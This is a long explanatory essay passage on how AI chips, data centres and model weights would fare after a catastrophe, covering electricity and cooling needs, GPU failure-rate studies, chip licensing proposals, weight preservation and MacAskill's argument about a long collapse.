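The grid would be the larger problem. A few trained people in control rooms balance supply and demand, and others run the power stations and repair the lines. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had some of its control-room staff live on site for weeks so that they wouldn't catch covid-19. That worked against a disease with a fairly low death rate, but with a much deadlier one there might be too few staff for such a plan, or too few willing to leave their families.

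The number of chips would not be a constraint. A pandemic that killed 99.9 per cent of people would leave about 8 million survivors and nearly four H100e for each of them. But they would be spread around the world, and few would know how to operate a power station or a server. Running the chips would be even harder in a collapse lasting decades.

### Electricity for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips

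Sastry and colleagues' figure of more than 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s works out at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the network. Cooling and electrical losses add around a tenth at the most efficient sites and half or more at ordinary ones, so the table assumes 30 per cent.

| H100 chips | Servers and network | With cooling and losses | A plant that could supply it |
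|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 MW | About 1.6 MW | One large diesel generator of the kind data centres keep for emergencies |
| 10,000 | 12.5 MW | About 16 MW | A small hydroelectric station or one industrial gas turbine |
| 100,000 | 125 MW | About 160 MW | A medium-sized gas or hydroelectric plant, or about a sixth of a large nuclear reactor |

The diesel generator in the first row would burn roughly 10,000 litres a day, or a full road tanker every three days. A country short of fuel might manage that for a month but hardly for years. A hydroelectric station would suit survivors much better, because it needs no fuel and can usually start without help from the grid. Most coal, gas and nuclear plants need outside electricity to run their pumps and fans before they can generate their own.

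Newer chips use less power for the same work. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts before cooling and provides roughly 180 H100e, so each H100e takes about 0.7 kilowatts. Survivors with Blackwells could run 100,000 H100e on little more than half the electricity in the table. A single rack can run on one trailer-mounted generator.

At the other extreme, a one-gigawatt campus uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, delivered through its own high-voltage lines and substations. Large transformers are mostly made to order, and even in peacetime a replacement can take years to arrive. If a war destroyed a campus's main transformers, the chips inside might have no grid supply for a long time. Engineers could still connect a smaller power plant to a few of the halls, or move the racks to wherever a dam was still working.

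On-site generation would help for a while. Most data centres keep diesel generators, typically with enough fuel for a day or two, and some AI campuses, including those in Memphis, have gas turbines. But the turbines need pipeline gas, and some pipelines rely on electric compressors, so a wide blackout might stop the gas as well.

AI clusters would also have to compete for whatever electricity remained. Sixteen megawatts is roughly the average consumption of 13,000 American homes, and 160 megawatts that of 130,000. Any sensible rationing plan would put hospitals and water pumps first. Planners could probably justify powering a few racks to answer medical or engineering questions, but a training run that used as much power as a city while people had no heating would be much harder to defend. Training could at least be scheduled around other demand, such as at night when most people need less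 electricity, because software can save the state of a run and continue later.

### Cooling, networks and staff

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat. If a data centre's cooling fails, an air-cooled server can run for a short time as long as its fans keep turning, but a liquid-cooled rack must shut down within minutes when its pumps stop. Mint's *Decoded* notes that wartime damage to power or cooling systems can put a data centre out of action even if its servers are intact.

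Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 10,000 H100s running all day would need about 440,000 litres, which would be hard to supply in a town whose waterworks have failed. Dry cooling avoids the problem but uses more electricity for fans, and in a cold climate outside air may be enough. A cold place with a river and a dam would therefore be a good site for salvaged chips, because it could provide cooling, water and electricity.

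The network inside a building matters more than an internet connection. A rack can run a large model with no outside connection, and people nearby can use it over a local cable. Training on thousands of chips requires fast switches and a lot of fibre between the racks, and moving a cluster means rebuilding that network. Even CoreWeave, with experienced crews and spare parts, needs weeks to install new chips in peacetime. Survivors would probably take longer, if they could do it at all.

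A few technicians can keep a hall of servers running, but they have to know which of the site's circuits feed which racks, where the valves are, and what the cooling system does when it restarts. Outsiders could probably work much of this out from labels and manuals in a standard building. They would find it harder at a campus that a cloud company had designed for its own machines.

### Software, licences and keys

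A GPU can't do anything useful without several layers of software. Firmware, which the maker stores on the board, starts the chip. A driver lets the operating system use it, and libraries that run on top of the driver do the mathematics of AI. A surviving server usually has working copies of all of these on its own disks, and many universities and companies keep further copies of the public parts. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so survivors couldn't easily write replacements and would have to keep the versions they had.

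The most common AI chips can mostly be used without a licence server, although writers on recovery from collapse sometimes claim that many high-end systems would be useless because their software must contact one. Nvidia's ordinary data-centre driver and CUDA, its programming toolkit, don't need a licence server, and neither do Linux and PyTorch, the free software on which much AI work runs. An exception is Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides one chip among several virtual machines and limits performance when it can't obtain a licence. Training doesn't need vGPU, and customers who use it can run the licence server in their own building.

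The claim is closer to the truth for the large cloud companies, whose login and scheduling systems may be in a different city from the chips. These companies also design some of their own servers with security chips that check the start-up software before the machine runs it. This protects against tampering but could also stop strangers from using a machine without the owner's signing keys. Google's TPUs would also be hard for strangers to use, since most of the people who know how to run a large TPU cluster work for Google. Controlling one of these data centers would be much less useful without the cooperation of its staff.

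Cloud companies normally encrypt their disks and often keep the keys on separate machines. If the keys were lost, nobody could read the disks, and any model weights on them would effectively be gone. The chips don't depend on those keys, and on an ordinary server survivors could install a new disk and fresh software.

### Chips that need permission to run

Governments worried about smuggling have become interested in building controls into AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding geolocation through a firmware update to help states locate the chips. A chip that only reported its location would keep working even if nobody was left to receive the report.

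Other proposals would let the authorities switch chips off. Sastry and colleagues describe one in which each chip holds a digital licence with a cryptographic signature. A regulator would periodically approve renewals, the chipmaker would administer them, and a chip whose licence had expired would slow down or stop. The appeal is that a smuggled chip would become useless when its licence ran out. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no such kill switch and argued against adding one.

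A licence of this kind could disable many of the chips that survived a catastrophe. Suppose every chip had a six-month licence and the renewal dates were spread evenly over the year. If the issuer vanished, half the chips would stop working within three months and all of them within six, including those in countries the war had not reached. If the issuer survived, it could decide which holders kept working chips, so physical possession would matter much less than it does today.

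Designers could reduce the danger in advance by making expired chips slow down instead of stopping, so that they could still run models even if they were too slow for serious training. They could also give several institutions in different countries the power to renew licences, or issue long emergency licences ahead of time and store them in safe places. Each of these measures would weaken the control that the licences were meant to provide. A smuggler might get hold of an emergency licence, for example. A government that adopted expiring licences would have to decide how much control to give up so that the world's chips would stay usable if it could no longer renew them.

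## How long would surviving chips last without replacements?

Estimates of how long a data-centre GPU lasts range from one year to well over ten. They differ partly because some count every interruption as the loss of a chip, whereas survivors with no new supply would care mainly about chips that fail permanently.

### How chips and servers fail

Heat causes much of the damage. A processor, its solder joints and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so every cycle of heating and cooling strains the joints, and eventually one may crack. In *Story of Two GPUs*, a study of the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) list these cycles as one reason a GPU "falls off the bus", meaning its server can no longer communicate with it. The graphics-industry analyst Jon Peddie argues in GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*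 that switching a chip on and off harms it more than running it steadily.

A GPU automatically corrects a single wrong bit in its memory, but it can't correct two wrong bits in the same place (a double-bit error). When this happens, an A100 or H100 stops the program using the faulty memory and swaps in a spare row at its next reset. Each chip can do this up to 512 times. If it can't find a spare, the errors may keep returning until someone replaces the chip. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once in ten years of running, and an A100, with less than half as much memory, about once in 32 years.

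The rest of the server wears out too. *Examining Failures and Repairs on Supercomputers with Multi-GPU Compute Nodes* (Taherin, Patel and colleagues, 2021) analyses the failure logs of two Japanese supercomputers, Tsubame-2 and Tsubame-3, which list failed fans, power supplies, disks, cables and circuit boards as well as GPUs. GPUs accounted for 44 per cent of the 897 failures on the older Tsubame-2 and 28 per cent of the 338 on Tsubame-3, where software caused half.

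Many faults need no new parts. On 6 November 2024 a double-bit memory error hit one of Delta's H100s, and the job running on it crashed 11 seconds later. The server needed a reset to swap in spare memory and took 19 hours to return to service. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting AI training quickly after a fault, distinguishes failures after which the same chips can resume work immediately from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training program fixed 73 per cent of failures.

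### Titan and Delta

The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee provides an unusually long record of GPU operation. It ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for about six productive years, and the laboratory's researchers studied more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates what share of a group is still alive after a given time, even when some members leave the study before they die.

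Cooling strongly affected how long GPUs lasted in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Titan supercomputer. Fans pushed cold air in at the bottom of each cabinet, so the GPUs at the top got air that the others had already warmed, and they failed sooner. Chips that did more work also failed more often, according to the laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*.

*SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of the Titan data, counts 19,319 GPUs, presumably including some replacements. The first failure was falling off the bus for 1,127 and a double-bit error for 3,093. Together that is 22 per cent of the GPUs over about six years, or roughly 4 per cent a year. The rate of permanent loss could be lower, because a GPU can survive its first failure, or higher for people working alone, because Titan's operators reworked the GPU assemblies twice and the circuit boards once.

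The last rework followed an unexpected fault. From 2016, about four years into Titan's life, GPUs began to fail because silver sulphide corrosion was damaging a small resistor on their boards. Sulphur compounds in the air cause this kind of corrosion, so a hall that took in smoke or coal fumes after a war might see more of it. As on Titan, a fleet can run well for years before a shared defect appears in thousands of chips at about the same time.

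Delta's chips are much closer to the ones survivors would have. Cui and colleagues followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, for a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors and the H100s had 1,821. Yet Delta's staff replaced only four A100s, which would no longer start, and two H100s, which had memory faults that the spare rows couldn't fix.

That works out to 0.4 per cent of A100s and 0.8 per cent of H100s a year. Two dead chips are too few for a firm rate, and the true H100 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Conditions on Delta were also easy on the chips. Water cooling kept them at around 40°C, they were busy only about half the time, and the count excludes a testing period in which staff removed many weak parts. The Tsubame logs provide a rough check. Tsubame-2 had roughly 398 GPU failures, or about 6 per cent of its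 GPUs a year, and Tsubame-3 had 94, or less than 2 per cent, though some of those failures needed only a reboot.

### Where the 9 per cent comes from

The most quoted failure rate for modern AI chips is 9 per cent a year. It goes back to Meta's training of Llama 3, an open-weights language model, on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, a news article for Tom's Hardware, turned this into a yearly rate. The sum is simple:

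(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent

Meta's table gives the 148 faults as 30.1 per cent of the total, but 30.1 per cent would be 126. Using 126 lowers the yearly rate to about 8 per cent.

A larger problem is that Shilov's calculation treats each interruption Meta counted as a lost chip. Some GPUs probably failed, restarted and failed again. Software handled nearly all of the 419 interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. If restarts fixed 73 per cent of the failures, as in the 256-GPU study, about 2.4 per cent of the chips a year would have needed more than a restart, and some of those only a reset.

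Meta has since published figures from a larger job, on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and lists 155 memory faults and 50 faulty GPUs among the causes. If each server has eight GPUs, the list covers about ten weeks, and Shilov's method gives a failure rate of a little over 3 per cent a year. Including the faults listed under PCIe devices, some of which were in GPUs, raises the rate to 5 per cent.

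Meta achieved part of the fall from 9 per cent by quickly isolating misbehaving GPUs, some of which may never have returned to service. But the same data show that counting interruptions can overstate the number of faulty machines, since Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to just seven machines.

### "Three years at the most"

A much shorter estimate has circulated since 2024. Shilov's article quotes an unnamed architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet, as saying that a GPU at the usual 60 to 70 per cent utilisation lasts one or two years, three at most. Shilov couldn't verify who the person was. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the claim and adds that even lightly used chips last no more than five years.

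In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says the claim began as a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor. The screenshot apparently came from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions. He thinks such a service rewards people for sounding certain, and points out that someone who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have just given it. Google called the comments inaccurate.

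Goedecke has three main pieces of evidence for longer chip lifetimes. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, which uses chips first sold in 2020. On Titan, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the cabinets were still working after three years.

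These points refute the claim that chips last at most three years, but they are weaker evidence about the average lifespan. The old TPUs still in service don't show how many others failed, and Amazon can keep a server running by replacing the chips inside it. Titan's GPUs drew about a third of the power of an H100, and the better-cooled ones are a favourable sample, as Goedecke partly acknowledges.

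Accounting may also partly explain the short figure. Fortune (2026) reports that the large cloud companies write off their chips over five or six years, while one critic, Brightman, argues that the chips lose their economic value in about three. A chip's economic life ends when a newer one can earn more from the same electricity and floor space. After a catastrophe there would be no newer chips, so an H100 that a cloud company would have scrapped in 2028 might still be among the best anyone had.

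Second-hand chips are a better guide to that situation. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 used Nvidia V100s, released in 2018, and ran it for a year on used motherboards, CPUs and network cards. They recorded 58 incidents. Resets fixed 50, and the other eight needed new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Only one of the 128 GPUs failed, but Cao and colleagues had stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones.

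The main evidence against this optimism comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping models running through hardware faults, cites IBM's report that hardware fails at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and that many faults need repair by the vendor. The rate presumably covers every part of a server, not only the GPUs. Even so, survivors would have no vendor to call, and a server with a dead motherboard would be unusable until someone found a replacement. Direct counts of discarded chips would settle much of the question. Meta tracks how often it swaps hardware in its Nvidia and AMD fleets, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), but large operators rarely publish such rates.

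### How the stock would shrink

If a fixed share *f* of the working chips fails each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. The table applies this formula to four failure rates.

| Yearly loss | Where the rate comes from | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | H100s replaced on Delta, rounded up | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 4% | First failures on Titan | 82% | 66% | 54% |
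| 9% | Llama 3 interruptions, treated as dead chips | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| 22% | IBM's lower monthly rate, with no repairs | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Of the 8 million H100e left in the nuclear war scenario, 5.3 million would still work after ten years at an annual failure rate of 4 per cent, or 3.1 million at 9 per cent. On the evidence so far, a rate of 1 to 4 per cent seems most likely for the chips themselves in a well-run data centre, at least for the first several years. The last row is closer to what would happen to complete servers if nobody repaired them.

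The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail permanently than a new one, which is probably wrong. Hardware failure rates often follow a "bathtub" curve, high at first, then low and steady, then high again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the first two phases on Delta and no sign of the third, but their A100s had been in service for only two and a half years. H100s first shipped in 2022, so there are no ten-year failure data for them. If 4 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year for six years and 15 per cent each year after that, 41 per cent would be left after ten years, compared with 66 per cent at a constant 4 per cent.

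Failures would also be scattered across servers. If 4 per cent of chips failed each year, 82 per cent would still work after five years, but only about one in five eight-chip servers would have all eight working. A program written for eight chips would be hard to run on most of the others, so someone would have to combine working chips from different servers.

### Making chips last longer

Running chips more gently is the easiest way to make the stock last longer. Operators can cap a GPU's power, which lowers its voltage and temperature. Speed falls proportionally less than power because chips are least efficient near their limit. Titan's experience suggests that better airflow would help too. Shilov's unnamed architect also recommended using chips less. A cloud company that did so would take longer to recover its investment. Survivors wouldn't have that problem, but they would have less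 computing power in the meantime.

Training only at night would heat and cool every chip once a day, which is a drawback given Peddie's warning about switching chips on and off. Keeping the machines warm and lightly loaded between sessions might be a reasonable compromise if there were enough power.

Survivors could make the stock last longer by running half the chips and storing the rest in dry, sealed packaging, since a chip without power has no current or heat to wear it out. The millions of chips in warehouses and unfinished data halls would also serve as a reserve. The benefit of storage is inferred from how chips wear, because the failure studies all follow machines in use. Damp, corrosion and ageing capacitors could still ruin stored boards, so it would be sensible to test a sample every year.

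Dead machines would be the main source of spare parts. In Cao and colleagues' cluster, seven of the eight broken parts were processors and network cards of types that survivors could take from ordinary servers. Reusing parts is easier with older designs, where a technician can replace a GPU module, than with Nvidia's newest racks, whose chips, boards, cooling plates and cables are made to fit one another. Cao and colleagues warn that owners of used hardware have no vendor support and must learn to diagnose and repair it themselves.

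Small workshops in Shenzhen already repair Nvidia chips that American export rules bar from sale in China, and one was reportedly handling hundreds a month in 2025. Such workshops can replace a blown capacitor or power regulator, resolder a joint, and test the result, but they can't repair the silicon itself. Memory is also hard to repair, because the memory stacks of an A100 or H100 sit in the same sealed package as the processor. Memory faults have become the most common hardware faults in Meta's training. A good workshop would therefore repair faulty boards more often than faulty chips.

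### Why training suffers before inference

In large training runs, all the GPUs must usually finish one step of the calculation before any can start the next one. When one GPU fails, the whole job may have to go back to its last saved copy, and this happens more often with more chips. According to *TrainMover* (2024), a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours between failures, and Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs averaged 2.7 hours. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting took up to 10 of those minutes, which left only 44 per cent of the time for training.

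They divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each training on its own share of the data. When a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80 per cent.

Survivors would probably train on far fewer chips, so interruptions would waste much less time. A 1,000-GPU job that failed three times a day and lost ten minutes each time would waste about 2 per cent of its time. Spares would be a bigger worry, because chips held in reserve can't do other work. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU run that had hardware trouble almost every week, and its developers kept it going by holding four extra servers in reserve. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job on machines like Delta's would need about 5 per cent extra hardware to stay available 99.9 per cent of the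 time.

Gradual chip failures would delay a long training run only modestly. The first section's example, a run that would take 10,000 chips two and a half years, would take about seven weeks longer if 4 per cent of the chips failed each year and about four months longer at 9 per cent, provided that the software could continue the run on fewer chips as others failed.

Undetected errors could do more harm. A worn GPU can return a wrong number without reporting a fault, and in training that number may spread through the model. Salpekar and colleagues traced one such case to 32 out of 2 trillion parameters, and such investigations took them several hours to several days. A small team with ageing chips would probably face these errors more often and have fewer people to find them.

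Inference tolerates hardware failures better than training because copies of a model work independently. If a server running one copy breaks, users can switch to another, and Cao and colleagues needed only 10 per cent spare capacity for their cluster. They also split a 70-billion-parameter model across up to 80 old GPUs, each of which held a small slice and passed its results to the next. This needs links only about a hundredth as fast as those between V100s. However, all 128 V100s together produced about a thirteenth as much text as eight H100s, at roughly thirty times the electricity cost per word.

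The largest models are more vulnerable to chip failures, because one copy can occupy many chips and a single failure then stops it. *ReviveMoE* describes a way to resume work on the remaining hardware without waiting for a repair. Survivors with a choice of models would benefit from running several small ones alongside the best one, so that losing a rack wouldn't leave them without a working model.

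## Would trained models survive, and what would they be worth?

Running a trained model doesn't wear out its weights, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. A model disappears only when every disk that holds it burns, decays or becomes unreadable, so its chances of surviving depend mostly on how many copies exist and where they are.

### Open weights

Most people download open-weights models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish them. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the small versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and more than 500 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The small Qwen models have between 0.6 billion and 7 billion parameters (weights).

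Download counts overstate how many lasting copies of a model exist, because automated systems often fetch a model, use it, delete it and fetch it again the next day. Derivatives, the modified versions that users publish, are better evidence, because whoever makes one must first have had the original. According to Constellation Research, a mid-2026 Hugging Face report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. One user can publish dozens, so nobody knows how many people keep a Qwen model on their own disks, but probably at least thousands do.

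Some models have been copied far more than others. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most popular models (0.01 per cent of the total) account for almost half of all downloads, while about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and that no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. The models with the most copies are therefore small and fairly old.

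The best open models are much larger. theCUBE Research reports that in the first seven months of 2026, each month's largest Chinese release had between about 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, and that Chinese laboratories repeatedly released larger open models than American laboratories did. Few individuals can run models of that size. Most copies are in the data centres of companies that sell access to them, and others are at universities and on enthusiasts' drives. In China, Alibaba's public ModelScope site hosts many of the same models as Hugging Face.

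Even a few hundred copies would make a model much more likely to survive. If *n* copies each have an independent chance *s* of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. To use invented numbers, suppose 500 people in different places each had a large model on a drive, and each drive had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving a war. The chance that at least one copy survived would be more than 99 per cent. If the model were instead stored in three data centres, each with a 10 per cent chance of surviving, the figure would be 27 per cent. The data centres' chances wouldn't be independent, though, because an enemy who struck one would probably strike the others. Survivors would also have to find the drive, which could be hard without an internet connection if its owner had never told anyone about it.

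### Closed weights

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models and keep the weights secret, because anyone who copied the file could run the model without paying. They limit the number of staff with access to the weights, and they encrypt the disks, so a surviving disk would be useless without its encryption keys. But a closed model that serves millions of people must be loaded in many data centres, some of them abroad, whereas copies of a retired model may exist only in storage.

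In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives reasons that have little to do with catastrophes: users who value a particular model, researchers who want to compare old models with new ones, and the possible welfare of the models. It also mentions Anthropic's hope of making past models publicly available again.

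Storing an old model is cheap compared with running it, because storage takes only space on a few drives, while serving the model occupies chips all day. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number, according to a passage quoted in *On model weight preservation* by the mathematician Olle Häggström.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights ends if the company does. He suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to then look after the weights until they are safe to release. To be useful after a nuclear war, this guardian would need to be in another country and have both the files and the keys. Each extra copy would also give thieves another target, so a laboratory more worried about theft than war would have good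 reason to refuse.

### File sizes and machines

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Developers often shrink models further by quantising them, which means storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the file is 500 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality. Unsloth, an account that publishes such reduced versions, is one of the largest sources of derivative models on Hugging Face.

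To run the model at a useful speed, a machine must hold the weights in fast memory, not just on a drive, along with the data the model has computed from the conversation so far. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, and two standard eight-chip servers would be a realistic minimum. The 2.78-trillion-parameter model needs 35 H100s for the weights alone, which agrees with Sastry and colleagues' "few dozen chips". One rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips has about 13 terabytes of memory and could hold four copies of those weights.

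The table gives the sizes and a realistic machine for each. The power figures use the 1.25 kilowatts per H100 from the earlier estimate and exclude cooling.

| Weights | File at one byte each | File at half a byte each | A machine that could run it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | A laptop with 8 GB of memory, using the smaller file | About 50 watts |
| 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB | One H100, using the smaller file | 1.25 kW |
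| 1 trillion | 1 TB | 500 GB | Two eight-H100 servers, or one with the smaller file | 20 kW, or 10 kW |
| 2.78 trillion | 2.78 TB | 1.39 TB | Five eight-H100 servers, or three with the smaller file | 50 kW, or 30 kW |

Survivors without AI chips could still run a fairly large model slowly. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, or piece of a word. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. A modern server processor can read roughly 460 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory. At one byte per weight, it could produce at most 12 tokens a second and perhaps half that in practice, which is about as fast as a person reads. The server would need around 768 gigabytes of memory and would draw less power than an electric kettle.

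A laptop can run a 7-billion-weight model. If its memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the laptop can generate up to 14 tokens a second, because each token requires reading the whole 3.5-gigabyte file. A village clinic could charge the laptop from a solar panel and keep it going for years, although the model's answers would be much less reliable than those of the largest models.

### Weights as stored computation

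A file of weights is the result of all the arithmetic done in training, so anyone who copies the file gets that result without repeating the work.

Few developers of large open models publish how many hours their chips ran. DeepSeek reported in its V3 technical report of December 2024 that training took 2.79 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links made for the Chinese market. That is about 57 days of continuous running. A group with a single server of eight of these chips would need about 40 years to repeat the training. Copying the weights, which come to roughly 690 gigabytes, would take about six minutes on a good solid-state drive and a little over an hour on an ordinary hard drive.

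OpenAI published a similar figure in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 117 billion weights. Training took 2.1 million H100-hours. OpenAI released the model in a heavily quantised form, so the file is only about 60 gigabytes and the same solid-state drive would copy it in half a minute.

These figures leave out some of the work that went into the models. DeepSeek's count covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments with different designs. Someone with a surviving copy would not have to repeat that work either.

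The value of the saved computation depends on how many chips the holder has. A group with 10,000 H800s could repeat DeepSeek's final run in under 12 days if it had the data and the code, so losing the weights would be a nuisance. A university with two dozen chips could not replace them. Surviving weights therefore narrow the gap between groups with many chips and those with few, at least for running and adapting models.

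Even when developers release a model's weights, they usually keep the training data, much of the code and the record of failed attempts. Someone who has only the weights can use the model but can't easily work out from them how it was trained.

### What a holder could do with a model

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch, and newer methods have reduced it further. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra weights that adjust the model's output. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues combined this with quantisation and fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model in 24 hours on one professional GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. With one such chip in working order, survivors could adapt a model of that size to the local language or to the manuals for the pumps they had.

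A small group could also distill a large model into a smaller one. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models, built by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The smallest had 1.5 billion weights. If each example averaged 2,000 tokens, one eight-chip server writing 2,000 tokens a second would finish the whole set in just over nine days. Survivors with one working server could then give thousands of people a small model for their laptops, and could keep giving it out after the server had failed. The small model would copy the large one's mistakes along with its skills, so someone would have to check the examples.

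Surviving models could also act as research assistants. They can write and debug programs, explain technical papers, or suggest why a server keeps crashing. Their help would be most reliable where a person can easily test the answer, such as by running a program. A chemical recipe is much harder to check without a laboratory. The models would also have no information about the catastrophe, because their training data would predate it.

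Some people value the weights as an archive. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, describes DeepSeek-V3 as a lossy compressed view of the internet, one that keeps the gist and loses much of the detail. He argues that preserving every web page is too expensive, whereas keeping the published weights safe is far simpler. He still wants people to support the Internet Archive.

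For plain facts, a survivor would do better with the original text where it exists. The text of the English Wikipedia compresses to roughly 25 gigabytes, less than half the size of gpt-oss-120b, and it doesn't invent things in the way a language model does. A survivor with both could use the model to find and explain a passage, then check the explanation against the text. Both would easily fit on one drive.

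### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months, which is at the short end of the estimates in the first section. If that figure is right, losing every closed model would reduce the world's AI capability much less than losing the chips would.

The real loss would probably be larger. Estimates of the lag cover only models that outsiders can test, and laboratories also have unreleased models that may be months ahead of anything on sale. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models, because developers sometimes tune a model to do well on popular tests. Both effects are hard to measure from outside, but even a lag of a year would be short compared with the time needed to rebuild a chip factory.

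The best open models are four months behind the state of the art, but only a well-equipped group could run them at full speed. The models on most people's drives are much further behind. After a war, a data centre that still had a trillion-weight model could run something close to the pre-war state of the art, while most other survivors would have a laptop model from several years earlier. Copying the larger file would not help them unless they had a machine with enough memory to run it.

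If Chinese laboratories are still releasing the largest open models when a catastrophe comes, American survivors who had lost their own closed models might have to rely on Chinese ones. The survivors could run and fine-tune these models without anyone's permission, but the Chinese laboratories would keep the advantage of having the data, the code and the people, provided that those survived.

### MacAskill's argument about a long collapse

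So far the copies have only had to last through a war or a shortage of a few years. The philosopher William MacAskill considers a much longer setback in his essay *Rerunning the Time of Perils*. The "time of perils" is the period in which humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet made itself safe. In MacAskill's scenario, civilisation builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and survives, but a catastrophe then sets technology back by at least a century. The survivors eventually have to build advanced AI again and face the same dangers.

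He calls the added danger "Sisyphus risk". If *p* is the chance of an existential catastrophe each time and *q* is the chance of a setback after surviving the first attempt, the total risk is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*

With both at 10 per cent, the second attempt adds about one percentage point. The survival of AI systems matters to his argument because the second attempt would be safer if people kept a working superintelligence that did what its makers wanted, or good records of how to make one. He thinks that by default they would keep very little of either.

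Part of his case is about storage. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away, and consumer drives may begin losing data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data for longer, but their moving parts deteriorate, and a drive unused for decades may need a technician with a clean room to get it spinning safely. He expects that if the grid stayed down for years, almost all neglected digital archives would be lost to decay, corrosion or fire.

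Solid-state drives can lose their data when left without power, and the problem may be worse for data centres than for homes. At the end of its rated life, a consumer drive must keep its data without power for one year at 30°C under the industry standard, while a data-centre drive must do so for three months at 40°C. Drives that have seen little use generally keep their data much longer, so a model on a barely used drive in a cool cupboard might outlast one on a heavily used drive in a data centre.

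MacAskill makes a similar argument about hardware. Capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and software depends on drivers, operating systems and libraries that all have to match. He concludes that a society returning to its data centres after decades would find that most of the machines no longer start. He also thinks researchers' practical expertise would be lost.

The essay gives rough durations, not measured failure rates. MacAskill said in the comments that he drafted it largely with AI, in about a day, as an experiment. When a reader noticed that a central concept changed meaning between sections, MacAskill replied that this was a common fault of AI writing and that he had missed it. The claims about hardware may still be right, but they are better read as a plausible sketch than as research on how equipment ages.

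In *All of Aaron Bergman's Comments + Replies*, Bergman accepts that a single device won't last but thinks MacAskill underrates how easily people can copy files. People only have to copy the data to a new device before the old one fails. Bergman compares this with DNA, which outlasts every person who carries it. He concedes that MacAskill would be right if a collapse destroyed the ability to make drives and computers for long enough.

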